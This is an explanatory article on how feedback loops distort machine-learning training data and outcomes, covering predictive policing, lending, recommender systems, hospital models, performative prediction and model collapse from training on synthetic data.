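# How feedback loops distort AI training data, model behaviour and users when monitoring or data correction fails

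## What is a feedback loop in an AI system, and when does it cause distortion?

A feedback loop in an artificial intelligence (AI) system occurs when the system's output affects its later input. For example, a bank's lending software decides who gets a loan, and the bank uses those borrowers' repayment records to build the next version. A chatbot's answers end up on web pages, which developers collect to build later chatbots. A video site recommends clips, viewers click on some of them, and the clicks shape the next recommendations. Such loops are hard to avoid wherever people react to a system's output. They cause distortion when an error in the output is later treated as independent evidence, and the next version of the system repeats or enlarges it.

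Most of these systems use machine learning, in which developers train a model on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Training is a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples, which are called training data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers may also train a model with a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely. For a chatbot, part of that score may come from users' ratings.

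Checking whether any of this has worked requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer established independently of the system. For a loan, that is whether the borrower would repay. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) explains that nobody knows the ground truth at the moment of decision. The bank has to act on a prediction, and its action can affect what it later records as the outcome.

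### One trip round the loop

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes one full cycle of a feedback loop in a photo-tagging model. Developers collect photos and their human-written tags from the internet, then train a model to predict the tags. After release, some users still tag their photos by hand, while others post the model's tags. When the developers collect photos again to train an update, the new data mixes human tags with the model's own. If the old model tended to tag female doctors as nurses, the update trains on photos of female doctors tagged "nurse". Taori and Hashimoto also report that Google researchers began watermarking their translation model's output so that they could recognise it later, because they feared training the model on its own online translations.

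How far the error grows depends partly on how the model labels ambiguous cases. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a set of photos in which nothing distinguishes a doctor from a nurse, and two thirds of the people are nurses. A model that always picks the most likely tag will label everyone a nurse, so the share of nurses rises from 67% in the training data to 100% in the newly tagged photos. A model that assigns the two tags at random, in the proportions of the training data, keeps the share at 67%. But it mislabels 44% of the photos, against 33% for the model that always picks "nurse", so a team that monitored only accuracy would choose the model that skews the data.

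People can intervene at two points on this circuit. Monitoring happens at the output, and means measuring a system and its effects after it has gone into use, for example by checking what tags the model produces and what users do with them. Data correction happens between collection and training, and means finding wrong or contaminated data and removing, relabelling or replacing it. Correction usually depends on monitoring, since somebody has to notice that the nurse tags are wrong before anyone can fix them.

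Tests before release cannot replace monitoring after it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. Feedback loops are especially hard to test before release, because the loop does not exist until users start posting the model's tags. The report lists capturing feedback loops between humans and AI as an unsolved problem in monitoring.

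### Where a loop can close

The photo loop works by changing the training data, but a system's decisions can change other things too. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) divided automated decision-making into stages, starting with the person who turns up. They identified five types of loop based on which stages the final decision can change, and checked these against 24 earlier papers. They also simulated each type on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two groups, where software decides whether to recommend a particular item.

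A sampling loop changes who uses the system. Voice assistants, for example, have worked better for native speakers than for people with foreign accents. If the second group stops using them, the company collects recordings only from the customers it already serves well, and the next version may be even worse for everyone else. This loss of users is a plausible consequence of the documented accent gap, but Pagan and colleagues described it without measuring it. In their simulation, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers joined in proportion to each group's current share of the platform. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89.

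In an individual loop, the system's output changes the person. A news feed that keeps showing someone one side of a political question may shift that person's opinion. Their later clicks then reflect the new opinion quite accurately, so relabelling the data cannot help.

A feature loop changes a person's measurements without changing the person. For example, a borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score, which makes the next loan easier to get. An equally reliable applicant whom the bank turned down doesn't get that chance to improve their score.

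An outcome loop changes the result the system was trying to predict. For example, a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a higher interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, and if the borrower defaults, the bank's records show a correct prediction. The loop closes when the bank uses those records to train or check its next model.

The last type, the model loop, determines which cases enter the training data. An employer finds out how well people do the job only if it hires them, so a hiring model never receives evidence about the good candidates it rejected. The resulting records have selective labels, meaning they contain outcomes only for the cases the system acted on or showed. The best-known example is predictive policing, where software sends patrols to some districts and the patrols then record crime there.

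These types often occur together. One lender's decisions can discourage a group from applying, affect a borrower's finances, change their credit score, make them more likely to default, and determine whose repayments the lender sees.

Well before this classification, Sculley, Holt and colleagues listed feedback loops among the maintenance problems that Google's engineers had met in live systems, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They distinguished direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. On a shopping page, for example, one system may choose the products and another the reviews. Improving either system changes what people click on, and so changes the other's data. Hidden loops can also connect systems with different owners, as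 when a bug in one investment firm's stock-market model alters the trading of a rival firm's model. Developers can recognise a direct loop as a statistical problem, but there may be no team that can see both systems in a hidden loop. Sculley and colleagues add that any loop is harder to detect when it works gradually, as it may when developers seldom update the model.

### Loops, drift and poisoning

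Drift is any change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that influence their own outcomes, separates drift caused by the system from drift with other causes. Only the first kind belongs to a feedback loop. For example, a hospital's patients change as the population ages, whatever software the hospital runs, but a tool that decides how urgently patients need care may itself alter who arrives and when.

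A feedback loop and ordinary drift can look the same on a chart, and neither requires anyone to change the system. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, notes that drift can silently degrade a deployed model while its code, data and settings stay the same. Ordinary drift would have happened even with the system switched off, whereas a loop depends on the system's own influence. When the world has changed by itself, developers can usually retrain on recent data. In a loop, the recent data already carry the system's influence, so retraining on them may pass the error on.

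Feedback loops arise from the ordinary running of a system, unlike data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad data on purpose. Pagan and colleagues note that the damage can look similar, since both can corrupt the training data, and they suggest trying some defences against poisoning on loops as well. Gaming a system falls between the two. For example, a loan applicant may open several credit lines to look more creditworthy without becoming any better able to repay. Pagan and colleagues count this as a feedback loop because the applicant is reacting to the lender's decisions, and they call it adversarial.

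### Why some loops dampen error

Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital examples of predictions that influence what happens to the patient. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, but the prediction negates itself because staff arrange extra follow-up care and the patient stays well. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will die, and the prediction fulfils itself because doctors withdraw life-saving treatment in favour of supportive care and the patient dies.

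The records make the wrong model look more accurate, because they show the death as a correct forecast and the prevented readmission as a false alarm. If the hospital retrained on these records without noting who had received follow-up care, the new model would rate similar patients as safe, staff would stop the follow-up, and the readmissions would return. A loop in which predictions lead people to prevent the predicted outcome can therefore swing back and forth without settling.

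Control engineers call a loop positive, or reinforcing, when it amplifies its inputs, and negative, or balancing, when it weakens them. Pagan and colleagues find these terms ambiguous, partly because other fields use "negative" to mean harmful, and prefer to ask whether a loop settles and where. In their simulations, the feature and outcome loops both settled, but only the feature loop settled close to users' real interests. In that loop, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest in the item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round added accurate information about what users liked, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost disappeared. In the outcome loop, predictions settled about 0.2 away from users' real interests, too high for one group and too low for the other, because the recommendations had changed what users clicked and the model accurately fitted those changed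 clicks.

So a great deal depends on whether each round brings in information that the system did not itself produce. Taori and Hashimoto prove a version of this for the photo-tagging kind of loop. Suppose that each newly trained model adds at most an amount δ to the bias in its training data, and that every round brings m examples with human labels and k with the model's. Then the total added bias never exceeds

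(m + k) / m × δ

however many rounds go by. With three machine-tagged photos for every hand-tagged one, the ceiling is 4δ. With nine, it is 10δ. If people stop tagging altogether, the formula gives no ceiling. Training purely on synthetic data, meaning data that a model produced, is also the setting in which researchers worry most about model collapse, the loss of rare cases and then of quality.

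### A simple model of gain and correction

A small calculation shows how the growth of an error competes with its correction. It is only an illustration, and the numbers do not describe any real system. The loop gain, g, is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies an existing error; above 1, the error grows. Each round also adds some fresh error, s. Before the next training run, data correction removes a share c of everything that has built up. Then

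next error = (1 − c) × (g × error + s)

Take a gain of 1.2 and one unit of fresh error per round, and start with no error at all.

| Share removed each round | Existing error multiplies by | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 20 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 26.0 | 186.7 | keeps growing |
| 10% | 1.08 | 13.0 | 41.2 | keeps growing |
| 20% | 0.96 | 6.7 | 11.2 | settles at 20 |
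| 25% | 0.90 | 4.9 | 6.6 | settles at 7.5 |

The break-even share is 1 − 1/g, here about 17%. Removing a smaller share slows the growth but doesn't stop it. After ten rounds, a team that removes 10% of the error each round has half the error it would otherwise have had, so it might well conclude that its correction works even though the error is still growing. If the team removes slightly more than the break-even share, the error stops growing, but at a high level. If the gain were 0.8, the error would settle at 5 even with no correction.

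A single clean-up does not stop error from building up again. Suppose the team makes no routine corrections, discovers an error of 26 after ten rounds and removes all of it. Because the gain and the amount of fresh error added each round have not changed, the error is 26 again ten rounds later. If the clean-up removes only nine tenths of the error, the total passes 26 in the eighth round after the clean-up. A lasting repair has to lower the gain, reduce the fresh error or keep correcting every round.

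*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) contains a similar calculation for developers who repeatedly retrain a model on data that the model has influenced. In the basic version, β measures the strength of that influence, and the developers can apply a penalty δ that shrinks all predictions. Retraining settles only if the absolute value of β is below 1 + δ. If β is 1.2, the penalty has to exceed 0.2, which means shrinking every prediction by more than a sixth, the same 17% threshold as before. A negative β describes self-defeating predictions, such as when a traffic app recommends a route and the drivers who follow its advice congest it. If β is below −1 and there is no penalty, the predictions swing back and forth by a larger amount with each retraining.

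Hardt is more hopeful about feedback loops than much of the earlier work. Even if a click depends 90% on where the platform displayed an item and only 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. At that strength, the initial error takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth. The penalty also shrinks the true signal along with the error, so retraining preserves the ranking of the items but not their absolute scores.

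The more serious limit is the assumption that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, even if rarely. A video site that occasionally shows every video to someone may meet this assumption, but a lender that never lends to a certain kind of applicant does not, because it has no repayment data from them to use in retraining.

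## How do a system's decisions corrupt the records it learns from?

A bank sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so a model that helps choose borrowers also affects which outcomes the bank records. Such records are said to have selective labels. Retraining on them can correct the model when it underestimates a group's risk, but not when it overestimates the risk so much that the bank rejects the whole group. Suppose a lending model puts the risk of default at 5% for café owners and 15% for taxi drivers, and the true figures are the reverse. The bank lends to the café owners and records their defaults, so the next model rates café owners as riskier. But it rejects the taxi drivers, so it never collects the repayment data that would correct the 15% estimate. Testing the model on past borrowers won't expose the error either, because none of them are taxi drivers.

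Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products a site shows each user, have a similar gap because they collect clicks only on the items they showed. A rarely shown song gets few clicks however good it is, and if the developers read the missing clicks as a lack of interest, the next version will show it even less. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, point out that these clicks can enter the test data as well as the training data, in which case the developers grade the system on how well it predicts reactions to items it chose to show.

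### Two districts with equal crime

Researchers have analysed this kind of loop in most detail for predictive policing. The software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen, and police send patrols there. Some of the records come from residents who call the police. Others come from officers who notice offences on patrol, so those records depend on where the software sent the officers.

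Take two districts, A and B, with exactly the same amount of crime. For historical reasons, the police have 60 recorded crimes in A and 40 in B. They run 100 patrols a month, one patrol in ten discovers a crime, and residents report nothing. What happens to A's share of the record depends on how the police assign the patrols:

| Months | Equal patrols in A and B | Patrols in proportion to the record | All patrols to the district with more records |
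|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| 50 | 52% | 60% | 93% |
| 100 | 51% | 60% | 96% |

Equal patrols gradually correct the record. Under the proportional rule, officers discover six crimes a month in A and four in B, so the new data seem to confirm the old split. The loop gain is 1, so the error neither grows nor shrinks. If the police always choose the district with more records, every newly recorded crime comes from A, and the split moves towards 100/0.

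The 60% in the proportional column is an average. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this rule with an urn of red and black balls. Each day, a ball is drawn at random, and its colour determines which district the officer visits. The ball is then put back, and if the officer discovers a crime, another of the same colour is added. When the districts have equal crime, the long-run share of red balls is random. It follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the starting counts. The final share typically differs from 60% by about 5 percentage points if the record starts at 60 and 40, but by 15 points if it starts at 6 and 4, because the first few discoveries then change the share much more. The police don't learn in either case that the districts have equal crime.

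The proportional rule also concentrates patrols in one district if crime rates differ even slightly. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with a crime rate of 11% in one district and 10% in the other, all patrols go to the first in the very long run. Starting from a record of 100 crimes split evenly between the districts, the average path of their urn model needs about 7,200 records to reach a 60/40 split, and over a trillion to reach 90/10. A system that discards old records reaches such splits much sooner, because each new discovery makes up a larger share of the records that remain.

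Crimes that residents report can hold the loop back, because they come in wherever the patrols are. Let w be the weight that the system gives to reported crimes, 1 − w the weight of discovered ones, and λ the crime rate in each district. A's share of the record, x, then settles where

x / (1 − x) = λ_A [w + (1 − w)x] / (λ_B [w + (1 − w)(1 − x)])

In the 11% and 10% example, the correct share for the first district is 52.4%. The share settles at 53.6% when reported crimes get half the weight and at 62% when they get a tenth. It goes to 100% only when reports get no weight. As Ensign and colleagues stress, reports cannot remove the distortion entirely, but a modest amount of independent information removes most of it in this example. The calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably.

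### Simulated patrols in real cities

*To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) drew attention to the problem. Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of actual drug use, which they built from a national health survey and a synthetic population matched to the city's residents. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

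Lum and Isaac then ran these records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading predictive policing product. PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks so that each recorded crime raises the predicted risk nearby by an amount that fades with time. For every day of 2011, they noted which squares of the city the algorithm would have marked for patrol. The algorithm would have targeted black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

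That result shows a model inheriting a bias, but there was no feedback loop because the simulated patrols did not change the records. To add one, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the rest then kept growing.

Readers also asked whether the findings applied to PredPol, which uses crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But "crime reports" may include both calls from residents and offences that officers found themselves, and the strength of the feedback loop depends on the proportion of each.

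Ensign and colleagues reused the Oakland data to test their urn model. They compared the district with the most drug records, which had 609, with a randomly chosen district that had 7. Estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first district, so patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 61% of officers there. When the simulation used only discovered crimes and gradually dropped old ones, it eventually sent every officer to the first district. The researchers also ran 300 simulations of PredPol's own algorithm, each covering a year. Its forecasts varied widely between runs, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback when many of the crimes were reported rather than discovered. The forecasts moved close to the true rates once the researchers discarded some discoveries from the heavily patrolled district.

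*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. In the model, districts where victims rarely reported crimes got fewer predicted hot spots than their actual crime justified. Relying on residents' reports can therefore replace one bias with another.

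Semsar and colleagues also discuss a 2022 experiment in which Chapman and colleagues scattered artificial crimes evenly and at random over a map and ran PredPol's method on them. After 48 simulated days, clear hot spots had appeared. When Chapman and colleagues stopped the patrols from influencing the data, no hot spots formed. Chapman and colleagues attributed the hot spots to the theory of crime behind the model. Semsar and colleagues suspect the patrol rule, which sent officers only to the ten top-ranked areas. Even with an accurate ranking, that rule would leave most areas without officers, although they were nearly identical to the ten chosen. This case is close to the one in the last column of the table above.

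A simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018, compared predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses much simpler statistics to send patrols to areas with many past crimes. Earlier work lacked this comparison. Hot-spot policing had a feedback loop as well. Predictive policing was on average more accurate and less biased over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the more biased of the two in a longer simulation. In some versions, including PredPol trained on all crimes from 2018 and 2019, the loop moved patrols towards white neighbourhoods. A feedback loop amplifies whatever imbalance the records contain, and the direction of the bias can differ from city to city.

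### What police departments' data show

All the results so far come from calculation or simulation. The main randomised trial took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, report that officers received a map of 20 small target areas each day. Each day was randomly assigned to either an algorithm or a human analyst, which chose the areas, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. The three divisions together supplied 510 test days, some on the same dates. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Arrests inside the target areas were roughly twice as high on the algorithm's days, but more crimes also occurred in those areas, and arrests per crime were no higher.

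Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, but the trial is still good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately change who got arrested, compared with an analyst's choices. It is much weaker evidence about feedback loops. It compared days when police used the algorithm with days when they used the analyst's choices, so an effect that built up slowly in the shared records would have influenced both. The algorithm also used only records of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which mostly come from victims' reports. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for arrests or for offences where police have more discretion.

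The news organisation The Markup (2021) obtained 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 US cities and counties. Most were for areas with more black, Latino and poor residents than the rest of the jurisdiction. Only 11 departments supplied arrest data, and their arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction. If the patrols discovered no additional crime, they added no extra crime records for the software to learn from. But The Markup could not establish whether officers had followed the predictions, because nearly every department refused to provide that information.

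*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021), a study of a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol, provides the clearest evidence that the predictions can change the records. In November 2019, the police department added two kinds of burglary to the crimes the software forecast, which changed the areas on officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old areas in the background but didn't send them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare areas that the algorithm chose and sent to police with areas that it chose in the same way but did not send.

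Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas per shift, nearly 30%, and did not seem to move to neighbouring areas. Traffic incidents rose, though the increase was only marginally significant. Calls about gunshots rose by about half a call per 1,000 areas. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but did not fall in proportion among black people.

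Jabri concludes that whether the loop dampens or amplifies depends on which crimes a department feeds into the software. Burglary and robbery would tend to dampen it, since patrols prevent those crimes and the area's predicted risk then drops. Offences that are discovered only when an officer is present would tend to amplify it. This department fed in both kinds, gunshot calls as well as thefts and assaults. Serious crime fell by several times more than gunshot calls rose, so the loop there probably dampened itself overall. Nearly the opposite happened in the Oakland simulations, where patrols found extra crime and prevented none.

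These three field studies show that predictions fall unevenly across neighbourhoods and that patrols can change what the police record. None of them followed a department's records through repeated updates of the software. The runaway loop has so far appeared only in simulations.

### Clicks on what the system chose to show

Recommender systems would be easier to study because they update often and their owners can experiment on live users. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from the number of flu-related searches, was an early warning about feedback loops. It overestimated flu cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac write that many people blame a change in another Google system, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to users who did not have flu. Flu Trends then counted those searches as signs of illness.

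Popularity can reinforce itself in a similar way, but not every such loop does harm. Stoecker and colleagues note that a good item may become popular because more people see it and like it. It is hard to tell how much of its popularity comes from its quality and how much from the system's earlier decisions to show it.

Developers have proposed many ways to correct for this, but most tests of them leave out the feedback loop. Stoecker and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of work on popularity bias, in which 115 of 127 studies used a fixed set of old data and never updated the model. Such a test can show that a correction works once, but not whether it keeps working when users react to the new recommendations and the system trains on those reactions. In simulations of a system that recommends social connections, Akpinar and colleagues (2022) found that corrections that worked at first could fail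 in the long run.

Stoecker and colleagues reviewed studies that had tested a correction over several rounds of retraining or on live users. They started with 347 records and found 24 such studies, 22 of them about recommender systems. Thirteen measured only performance, such as how often users clicked. Four measured only fairness, such as how evenly the system spread its recommendations across items. Seven measured both.

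Only three of the ten studies that included live users measured fairness. This is a serious gap because a higher click rate does not show that a correction has worked. Users can click only on what the system offers, so the click rate may rise while the range of items keeps shrinking. Seventeen of the 24 studies had at least one author from industry, which suggests that companies take the problem seriously but mostly judge solutions by commercial measures. The review searched only two main databases and one preprint server, so it may have missed some studies.

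### When treatment hides the danger

Hospitals usually record what happened to every patient they treat, so missing outcomes are less of a problem than in lending. But their records can still mislead, for example by making a high-risk patient look low-risk because follow-up care prevented a readmission.

Suppose 100 patients have a certain warning sign and 30 of them would deteriorate if nobody intervened. A model flags all 100, staff treat them, and only 5 deteriorate. If 5% is also the usual rate among patients without the sign, a model retrained on these records will treat the sign as harmless, even though patients who have it are still just as likely to deteriorate without treatment. Fybish and Susnjak classify this as concept shift, a change in the relation between patients' measurements and their outcomes.

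In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated how much damage this could do. They used records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would have happened if clinicians had acted on a model's warnings. They varied how often clinicians followed the warnings and how well the treatment worked. They then retrained the model on the altered records and again set it to catch 90% of deaths.

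After a single retraining, the model's specificity, meaning the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9% to 39%. To catch the same share of deaths, it raised many more false alarms. Using one model also degraded others. A model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if developers built it after a kidney-injury model had gone into use. When a hospital ran the two together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Google's engineers had described such hidden loops, which here connect two medical tools that may belong to different teams. Vaid and colleagues found no way of updating the models that worked in every case, and suggest that hospitals record when clinicians have used a model.

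In an earlier simulation, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues considered clinicians who sometimes trust a model's mistakes, so that the mistakes are recorded as correct. Repeatedly retraining the model on these records increased its rate of false alarms. A hospital could have this problem at the same time as the loop in Vaid and colleagues' study, which makes dangerous signs look safe.

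A harmful model may also keep its good test results. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, but radiotherapy may also help them more. If doctors withhold radiotherapy because a model predicts that these patients will die soon, the patients die even sooner. The model's discrimination, its ability to rank patients by risk, stays as good as before or improves.

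Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove mathematically that a class of such models exists. They also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed outcomes, and it was of no use for choosing treatments. Hospitals that treat stable accuracy as a sign of safety, a common practice in monitoring clinical models, could therefore approve a harmful model and reject a helpful one. Like the two simulations, these proofs do not measure harm in a working hospital.

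### When does repeated retraining settle?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave these problems a common mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that the world produces while that model is in use. Each retraining fits a new model to the data D(θ) produced under the current one. The process has reached a stable point when retraining on D(θ) gives back the same θ.

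Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining always reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ / L

where the three terms mean the following:

- ε is the sensitivity of the world to the model. If the model's numbers change by some amount, the data shift by at most ε times that amount. The shift is the least average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn the old data into the new.
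- L measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, the error score that training tries to minimise.
- γ measures how sharply that score rises as the model moves away from its best fit. If the score is almost flat around the best fit, γ is small, and slightly different data can produce a very different model.

Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. This ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain, and the condition keeps it below 1. If the ratio is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance. If it is 1 or more, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and in some cases the models swing back and forth or move further and further away. In Hardt's later calculation, the penalty that shrinks all predictions works by increasing γ.

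Retraining can settle at a stable point that is still a bad one. Suppose a bank charges riskier applicants more interest, which causes some defaults, and the true default rate is 5% plus half of whatever the bank predicts. If the bank starts by predicting 5%, 7.5% of borrowers default. It retrains, predicts 7.5% and sees 8.75% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 10%. The bank's predictions then match its records, so it has no reason to change anything, even though its own interest rates caused half of the defaults.

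Stability isn't even a guarantee of the lowest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues measure a model by its performative risk,

PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

which is its error on the data that it helps to create. With squared error as the loss, the bank's stable prediction of 10% has a performative risk of 0.09. If the bank predicted zero and charged no extra interest, 5% of borrowers would default and the risk would be only 0.05. Ordinary retraining never finds this better solution, because it takes the latest data as given and ignores how a different model would change them. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable point and the best point lie close together when the world is only weakly sensitive to the model.

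Low performative risk also doesn't mean that borrowers are doing well. A bank could make its predictions very accurate by charging so much interest that almost everyone defaults, because near-certain default is as easy to predict as near-certain repayment.

The theorem also assumes that each round of data depends only on the model in use at the time. But police records and credit histories accumulate over many years, so decisions made by a model replaced long ago can still be in the data used to train the next one.

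## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

A lending model influences its training data indirectly, because the bank only sees repayments from borrowers the model approved. Generative models, which produce text or images, can supply training data directly, and the next model may learn from their output as if people had produced it. If this happens often enough, it may lead to model collapse, in which models first lose rare cases and then decline in quality. The damage depends largely on whether the synthetic data replace the human data or are added to them.

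### How rare cases disappear

Several research groups warned of model collapse in 2023. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), a prominent study published in *Nature*, identified three sources of error that build up from one generation of models to the next. The main one arises because each model is trained on a finite sample.

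Suppose that one in every 1,000 documents a model writes mentions a rare disease. Developers generate 1,000 documents and train the next model on those alone. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or 37%. In that case, the disease is missing from the training data of the new model and all its successors. If two or three documents mention it, the next model writes about it too often. The number of mentions varies from generation to generation, but once it reaches zero it stays there. After ten generations, the chance that the disease has vanished is about 84%. For a disease that starts in one document out of 100, it is about 18%.

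The other two errors come from the model and its training. A model may be too simple for the data. If the data form two clusters and the model can represent only one, it will place many of the cases it generates in the empty space between them. The training procedure may produce a poor fit even with unlimited data. A more flexible model does not always help, because it may copy chance features of its training sample more closely and pass them on to later models.

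### The bell-curve case

Researchers often study collapse with the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, because two numbers, the mean and the variance (a measure of spread), describe it completely. Here "training" means estimating those two numbers from n examples, and "generating" means drawing n new examples from the fitted curve.

The standard method of fitting, called maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the examples most probable. It measures their spread around their own average, and examples always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean. The method therefore underestimates the variance slightly:

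expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With 100 examples per generation, each generation keeps 99% of the previous generation's variance on average, so about 37% (0.99^100) is left after 100 generations. With 10,000 examples per generation, about 99% would be left after the same number of generations.

The average variance is higher than the variance in a typical run, because a few runs with unusually large variance pull it up. In half of all runs, less than about 13% of the variance remains after 100 generations of 100 examples each.

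Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the average shrinkage. Shumailov and colleagues made this correction and proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 if every generation has the same number of examples and trains only on the latest ones. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. The average over all runs stays at 100%, but the typical run falls to about 36% after 100 generations.

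### The *Nature* experiments

Shumailov and colleagues also tested real language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta with 125 million adjustable numbers, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and had the model write another 64 tokens after each block. They then fine-tuned the next generation on the resulting text, which was the same size as the original dataset.

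The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to real text. It was 115 before any fine-tuning. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations, so the later models had still learned most of the task. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the models got only slightly worse.

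As the text deteriorated, more and more of it consisted of sequences to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, but some of it was text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases made the results worse and doubled the perplexity.

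Finite samples may not explain all of this, because the researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Taori and Hashimoto's photo-tagging model skewed its data in a similar way when it always chose the most likely tag, however many photos it had. The researchers also tested only one small model, and only with fine-tuning, because training larger models from scratch would have used too much energy.

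### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Shumailov and colleagues circulated an early version of their work in 2023. Before *Nature* published the final version, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), objecting that developers do not discard their old data each time they train a new model. They therefore compared replacement, in which each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, with accumulation, in which each generation's output is added to the original data and earlier synthetic data.

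The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on very simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. Under replacement, the error on held-back stories rose with every generation. Under accumulation, it stayed level or fell for every model they tried. Accumulation also gives later models more training data, so the researchers tested replacement with a synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, but more slowly than under ordinary replacement.

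A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules gave similar results over eight generations. In an image generator trained on 200,000 photos of faces, however, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it. The later faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation between inputs and an outcome. The table gives the expected error after n generations as a multiple of the first model's error.

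| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing synthetic datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Under accumulation, the multiple is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The output of generation i makes up only 1/i of the pool when it joins, so its random noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The proof assumes that the true relation is linear, there are more examples than input variables, those variables are unrelated to one another, and every generation adds the same amount of data. It does not assume any new human data after the first round.

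The bell curve behaves similarly. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that under accumulation, the expected variance never falls below a fraction 1 − 2/n of the true variance, for n initial real examples. With 100 real examples, at least 98% of the variance remains on average, however many generations follow. With replacement, only 37% remains on average after 100 generations.

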